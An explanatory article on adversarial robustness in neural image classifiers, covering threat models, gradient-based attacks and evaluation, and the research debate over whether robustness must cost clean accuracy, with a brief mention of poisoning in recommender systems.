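# Why adversarial robustness is costly in neural classifiers and recommender systems

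## What adversarial robustness is and why ordinary training does not produce it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Current image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. These networks are very accurate on ordinary pictures, but without special measures they have almost no defence against pictures altered in this way.

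Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a standard example in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They tested a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used type of network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. The network labelled 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, a change that people barely notice. Some training methods partly remove this weakness, but they have considerable drawbacks.

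Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing, and they found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design. Between pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, 2% to 87% of the examples carried over, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation of the weakness and a fast attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provided the training objective and the attack on which most later defences build.

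### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual threat model for its public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters (the white-box setting), and may add to an image $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

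A norm measures the size of the change $\delta$. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value; the Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is 4/255 in the maximum norm. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 8/255 each value can change by up to eight levels in either direction, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

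An adversarial example is a picture, altered within the budget, that the network mislabels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. As explained below, this is an upper estimate of the share it would label correctly under every permitted change.

The budget is based on the assumption that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. This is mostly true at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that roughly 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so a network with human eyesight would score about 90% on the usual test. The budget also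 leaves out many changes that a real attacker could make, such as rotating the picture or shifting its colours, and Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

### Two training objectives

Training needs a loss, a number $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of picture $x$ a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. Standard training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the data:

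$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big].$$

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues, who made this min-max form central to the subject, trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. The form is attractive because a small value amounts to a guarantee. If the worst loss around an example is low, no permitted perturbation of that example can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

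The standard training objective contains no term for the inputs around an example. Suppose one network is right on every training picture but wrong on inputs at a distance of 0.03 from each, while another is right throughout that neighbourhood. If both assign the same probabilities to the training pictures, their losses are equal, so standard training does not favour the second. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent practically any function, including resistant ones, but that nothing in standard training specifies resistance.

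Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that in one setting training never arrives at a robust network, even though one exists. They considered two-layer networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The training examples are points in $d$ dimensions at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network for such data is easy to construct, with one unit for each example that responds to that example and to none of the others. To flip a label, an attacker must then move the input by a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{d}$, a distance comparable to the gaps between the examples.

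Gradient descent does not find this network. Earlier theorems show that, with the usual losses and very small training steps, a network that comes to fit the data drifts towards the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this minimisation problem.) For a linear classifier, this would also maximise robustness. But Vardi and colleagues show that every such solution for a two-layer network has a single weak direction, the sum of the training examples after each is multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. A short step along that direction or against it flips the network's prediction for every example. When there are about as many examples as dimensions and the examples are almost perpendicular to one another, the length of this step does not grow with $d$, while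 the hand-built network withstands steps that grow like $\sqrt{d}$.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks and, in its basic form, datasets no larger than roughly the number of input dimensions, although in the experiments the same perturbation also flipped nearly all labels in much larger datasets. The vulnerable direction it identifies depends only on the data, which fits the 2013 observation that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the argument to data that fall into well-separated clusters. For such data, gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions prevents harmful overfitting, so the network does well on new examples, but the same bias also leads to a non-robust network even though robust ones exist.

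### A linear example, and how far it carries

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

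An attacker with a budget of 8/255 wants to lower the score. The best plan is to subtract 8/255 from every value with a positive weight and add 8/255 to every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, and the 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. No single value has moved by more than 0.031. A cat with a score of 0.9 becomes a dog. (Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by about 0.02.)

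In general the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and with it the two training objectives become easy to compare. Write $s$ for the score counted in favour of the correct label. For logistic regression, the standard classifier of this linear kind, the ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ and the worst loss within the budget is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

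For the cat above, the first is 0.34 and the second is 0.73. Standard training lowers the first, which does not include $\|w\|_1$, so it does not penalize a model for spreading its evidence over thousands of small weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones. The attack budget was 0.25, far above 8/255, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

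Deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Near a given picture, the rate at which the loss changes depends on its gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. The gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights, so the largest increase in loss within the budget is approximately $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack based on this approximation. It computes the gradient once, then moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that FGSM works because designers choose components such as ReLU units for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. With the same budget of 0.25, one FGSM step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

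The damage grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, rather than in proportion to $d$ as the original account predicted. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, because the usual way of choosing starting weights gives them a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. (For 3,072 inputs that is 0.018, close to the 0.01 above.) They proved the $\sqrt{d}$ growth for most common designs at the start of training and found in experiments that it persists afterwards, though strong regularisation, a penalty on steep gradients, weakens it. They also observed that continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling could still add some test accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

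Theory for networks with random weights supports the same explanation. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that one step is enough to find an adversarial example, with a length on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ times that of the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks. Its proof shows that the gradient is large and that the network is locally linear, meaning that the gradient hardly changes over a wide region around the input. As Vardi and colleagues note, these proofs do not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

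Linearity explains less about networks that have had some defensive training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks became resistant to those examples but not to attacks that take several smaller steps. The loss surface curves within the budget, so several small steps can find adversarial examples that a single straight step misses. Researchers also disagree about the ultimate cause. Salvatore and colleagues list several rival explanations, including reliance on predictive but fragile patterns, and add a geometric one. In their account, the images that a standard network confidently classifies as "cat" spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over only 10 to 20. Almost any picture therefore lies close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

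### Projected gradient descent

The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the picture to the permitted region. The attacker begins at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, leaving the network's parameters alone. Each value then moves up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss. If a value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, the attacker sets it back to the limit: a colour value that began at 0.500 may end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats. FGSM is the special case of one full-sized step from the original picture.

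PGD might not find anything close to the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks they reached were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

Each training step ran a short PGD attack on a batch of images and then updated the network on the altered batch as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 per image, the wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design under standard training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

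### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Computing the exact robust accuracy requires ruling out every perturbation in the budget, which is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and impractical at scale. Published robust accuracy figures therefore come from attacks, and a better attack can only lower them.

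PGD itself can search badly, and Croce and Hein (2020) identified two causes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One is the fixed step size, which suits only some networks. The other is the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This can happen even when the network is no more secure, because multiplying all its output scores by a large constant pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing its decisions. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published defence with this property by a constant, PGD began to work.

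Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far;
- the same procedure with a different loss, a ratio of score differences that does not change when someone rescales the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
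- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published defences that involve no randomness. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the defences and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second.

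AutoAttack has since become the common test, but it too gives an upper estimate of a network's accuracy under attack. For one network it gave 18.50%, far below the 52.4% in the original paper. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. They therefore added an automatic warning for when Square Attack does noticeably better than the other attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. Their leaderboard also excludes designs that defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, such as networks whose gradients are zero or whose answers vary at random.

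### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks above are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data. Which matters more depends on who supplies that data. The owner of an image classifier can often choose the training pictures, but a recommender system, the software that ranks films, products or songs for each user, learns from ratings and clicks that anyone with an account can contribute. A seller can promote a product by registering fake users who rate popular items plausibly and give the product top marks. A limit of 8/255 per value has no meaning here, so the threat model instead limits the number of fake users and the number of ratings each may submit.

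### The four costs

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of robustness most closely in image classification, where robust networks are less accurate than ordinarily trained ones and need more data, larger models and more computation. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the two kinds of network, finds that the most recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training pictures, but the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024, trained on 300 million synthetic ones. Robust networks need to be larger because a boundary that stays some distance from every example is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every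 picture the same label, although standard training could make the same networks accurate. Computation increases with data and model size, and it increases further because the attack runs inside the training loop. Ten PGD steps multiply the computation in each training iteration by about nine. Training the 74% network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

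## Why robustness can require giving up accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove the loss of clean accuracy in robust networks or whether some data make it unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that it can be unavoidable, constructing a simple classification problem for which no classifier is both very accurate and very robust.

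### A problem with no accurate and robust solution

Each example in the problem has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features. One of them, the strong feature $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is an independent draw from a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

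If $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.87% of the time. If $p = 0.95$, the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier must use the weak features to do better on clean data.

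Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which is its mean for an example of the other class. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its accuracy of $p$ as long as the attacker can change it by less than 1.

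A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for $p$ of at least 0.5 and below 1 and a maximum-norm budget of at least $2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

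The proof is a counting argument. Out of 1,000 typical examples, the strong feature is right in 950 and wrong in 50, and in those 50 it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes. In the best case for robustness, all ten are among the 50 conflicts, so the classifier follows the strong feature in 20% of conflicts. The attack turns the other 950 examples into conflicts where the strong feature points to the true label and the weak ones point away from it. These are indistinguishable from natural conflicts, so the classifier again follows the strong feature 20% of the time and gets 190 right. In the remaining 50 examples, every feature now points to the wrong label and the classifier gets them all wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

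The argument holds however the classifier was found, for networks of any size, and even for a trainer who knows the distribution exactly, so more data would not help. But it does depend on how much the attacker can change each feature. If the limit is 0.01, the averaging classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, and at 0.03 it does no better than chance. The theorem applies only when the limit is at least 0.06.

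A second theorem compares standard and adversarial training on this problem, using a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. It assumes slightly more informative weak features ($\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 here) and $p$ of at most 0.975. Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both. This happens because the attack adds a penalty of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to a linear model's loss. A feature is then worth using only if its average agreement with the label is larger than $\varepsilon$, and the weak features fall below that.

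Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same threshold in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label. Adversarial training left weight only on the strongly related pixels, and the sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. They also applied standard training to only the few most predictive pixels, which produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised this classifier's clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

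### Fragile patterns in photographs

Whether the constructed problem has any bearing on image classification depends on whether photographs contain something like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. For a problem with two classes, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change:

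$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker within the budget can reverse the feature.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust features from non-robust ones. They built an altered training set using an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they took another at random and changed it over 1,000 gradient steps until both pictures produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the changed picture the first picture's label. Patterns that the robust network responds to still matched the label, while any other patterns came from the random picture and were unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with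 a network trained in the standard way.

They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The budgets in this experiment are measured in the Euclidean norm.

| Training method and training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
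| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, pictures matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, pictures matched to the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on data with most of the fragile patterns removed produced a partly robust network. It was far less robust than an adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was almost ten points lower than that of a network trained on the original pictures.

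Ilyas and colleagues built the other altered set to carry the opposite kind of information. They took each picture, picked a wrong class as the target, and ran 100 steps of PGD to make a standard network return that class. They kept the change within 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, so the picture looked the same to a person. Then they labeled it with the target class. A picture of a cat might now have the label "dog", and only the small change connected the picture with that label.

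A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. With randomly chosen targets, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. Ilyas and colleagues also made a version in which the target was always the next class on the list. This consistently paired the visible content of the pictures with the wrong label, so a network that had learned from that content would have failed the test, but the scores were 43.7% and 64.4%. Standard training on the original pictures gives 95.3% and 96.6%.

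The perturbations therefore contained real information about the classes. This may also explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set.

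A network that must ignore predictive patterns because an attacker could reverse them has less information to use, so it tends to lose some clean accuracy, though not always. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem with non-robust features in which standard training finds a fragile boundary, but adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robustness reduces accuracy only when the robust features alone cannot classify the data as accurately as all the features together.

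### Objections to the feature account

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected replies that several researchers wrote within months. One doubt was whether the mislabelled pictures contained only fragile patterns, since an attack on a standard network can also slightly strengthen robust patterns of the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh measured how much a network could learn from these robust patterns and found that they could account for a small amount of test accuracy when the targets were random. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the version with fixed targets controls for this leakage, because there the robust patterns are associated with the wrong class. That answer is convincing, so the fixed-target result of 43.7% is a safer figure for CIFAR-10 than the random-target result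 of 63.3%.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, questioned the definition of a useful non-robust feature. A feature can be the sum of a sturdy pattern that predicts the label and a fragile pattern unrelated to it. This sum still agrees with the label on average, and an attacker can still reverse it, so it meets the definition even though its fragile part does not help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such features, but pointed out that they could not explain the results on the mislabelled pictures, because a network that learned them would not have done well on ordinary pictures.

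Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A classifier he trained on them performed poorly on ordinary images. Such examples exploit peculiarities of one network and contain no information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that non-robust features are only one source of vulnerability. Robustness may therefore reduce accuracy when it requires giving up predictive patterns, but it need not when it only requires removing errors specific to one network.

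A later criticism concerns what "useful" means. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the picture-matching procedure and trained networks on the resulting pictures with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised. In self-supervised methods, a network learns from pictures alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches, and a simple linear classifier is then trained on what the network has learned. On CIFAR-10, pictures matched to a robust network gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave under the same method. For pictures matched to a standard network, the lowest figure was 31%.

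Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training and do not describe what is in the picture. They also find that the network trained on the "robust" pictures had only limited robustness to AutoAttack in the maximum norm. This weakens the claim that changing the data is enough to make a network robust. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of lost accuracy, because that explanation concerns classifiers trained with labels, and the shortcuts do make those classifiers more accurate.

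### The case that no loss is necessary

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued against an inherent trade-off in image classification. They reasoned that accuracy and robustness can conflict only if pictures of different classes are so close together that permitted changes could turn both into the same image. In four datasets, they measured how far each picture is from the nearest picture with a different label. They used the maximum norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

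| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

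On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ in at least one colour value by 0.212 or more, which is about 54 of the 255 levels. The attacker can change each colour value by at most eight levels. The figures exclude a few faulty pictures. In SVHN, for example, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 pictures, including a duplicate with two different labels.

They used such a gap to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assumes that any two pictures of different classes, including pictures not yet taken, are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier measures the distance from a new picture to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a change smaller than $r$, the picture is still less than $r$ from its own class and more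 than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays correct. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked training picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

This classifier's scores change slowly as the picture changes, unlike those of ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast a network's outputs can change within the budget around each test picture. On CIFAR-10, the average was 426 for standard training and 26 for adversarial training. Their paper also includes networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such a function and that the obstacle lies at least partly elsewhere.

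Yang and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy must come from the training methods, since a suitable classifier exists. They found that adversarially trained networks do far better on training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 99.84% on the training images and 83.51% on the test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. Standard training reached 93.81% on clean test images.

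They then tried dropout, a common remedy for such gaps. It switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under attack from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, while accuracy under attack fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. TRADES, another robust training method, improved on both measures with dropout. So part of the loss comes from how researchers train networks, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training with dropout was still more than eight points behind standard training in clean accuracy.

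### What the gap between classes leaves open

The measurements rule out the explanation that the benchmarks require contradictory answers. Apart from a handful of faulty pictures, no altered picture lies within the budget of two pictures with different labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the pictures a class could contain, while their measurements cover only those in the datasets. They consider the difference minor, since close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets.

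The constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues is a good check on this reasoning. Yang and colleagues say that it does not apply to photographs because its classes overlap. The classes do overlap in the distribution, but they would be far apart in a sample. Suppose someone drew 60,000 examples with 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. For two examples with opposite labels, the difference in a single weak feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and is smaller than 3 about 96.6% of the time. The chance that all 10,000 differences are smaller than 3 is around $10^{-150}$. There are fewer than two billion pairs, so practically every pair with opposite labels would be more than 3 apart. That is 50 times the budget of 0.06, while the gap on CIFAR-10 is about seven times the budget.

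The sample would therefore pass the separation test by a wide margin. A classifier that memorised those 60,000 examples could label all of them correctly under attack. Yet no classifier can exceed 95% in both clean and robust accuracy on fresh examples. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points are far apart almost whatever their labels, and a gap between sampled points says little about whether the classes themselves overlap. (Photographs are much less random than these examples, so the calculation does not show that their classes overlap either.)

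The gap between training and test scores is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues observed that networks fit the CIFAR-10 training data robustly but failed on new examples, and they read this as a failure to generalise that better methods could repair. It might equally reflect a limit in the data, since a flexible network trained on a sample from the constructed problem could show the same gap.

Human vision is better evidence that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would do considerably better than their best network on attacked images. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle patterns that people do not respond to. If so, any robust classifier, including a person, may be unable to match a standard network's clean accuracy.

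Even where a robust classifier certainly exists, it can be hard to learn. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but a trainer has only a few thousand examples. With only those examples, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new picture the label of the closest known one. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers are the same only when the number of examples is infinite. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mainly studies networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, also says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that do well on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. A robust classifier may also have to be more complex than an accurate one, which makes it harder to find.

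### Overlapping classes and small budgets

In many realistic problems, the classes overlap, so no classifier is right every time. The most accurate one, the Bayes classifier, assigns each input to whichever class is more probable for that input. If a different decision boundary works better under attack, adopting it reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a formula that shows when this happens. The data come from two normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary. The most accurate classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against an attacker with a Euclidean budget smaller than the length of $\mu$, the best weights are

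$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ is a number that grows with the budget. In effect, the robust classifier treats every feature as noisier than it is. This takes away the advantage of features with a small but very regular signal.

For example, let one feature have mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and another have mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 30 times the weight of the first and is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.58 cuts this to about 1%. The best robust classifier against this attacker gives the first feature more weight than the second, and is right 88% of the time on clean data and 69% under attack. If the two features had the same standard deviation, the two classifiers would be identical and robustness would not reduce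 clean accuracy. Kumano proves that such a trade-off can remain even with unlimited data in the simplified transformer networks he studies, which infer a new task from examples in their input.

The loss of accuracy can be very small when the attacker is weak. In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied inputs that consist of a single number. They proved, under mild conditions, that moving the decision boundary away from its most accurate position can always make the classifier less sensitive. They define sensitivity as the rate at which accuracy changes when an attacker shifts the distribution of the data, for example its mean, so the result does not directly concern norm-bounded changes to individual inputs. The trade-off is slight at first because the accuracy curve is flat at the most accurate position, so a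 small move loses almost no accuracy while sensitivity falls at a steady rate.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, published in October 2026, treat the norm-bounded case in any number of dimensions. They compare two regions of the input space: the region $A_0$ that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class, and the region $A_\varepsilon$ that the best robust classifier assigns to it. Their measure of geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that

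$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners,}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The theorem applies to two classes and assumes the trainer can choose any region as the classifier. The classes' probability densities must be continuous, at least one class must be possible at every point, and the difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Under these conditions, both classes occur on both sides of the boundary, so Morris and colleagues study overlapping classes, whereas Yang and colleagues assumed a gap between classes.

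The bound on how far the boundary moves also limits the loss of clean accuracy. Near the boundary the two classes are almost equally probable, so mislabelling points there lowers accuracy only slightly. Moving a smooth boundary by a small distance $h$ lowers accuracy roughly in proportion to $h^2$. Since $h$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, halving a small $\varepsilon$ cuts the largest possible loss to about a quarter.

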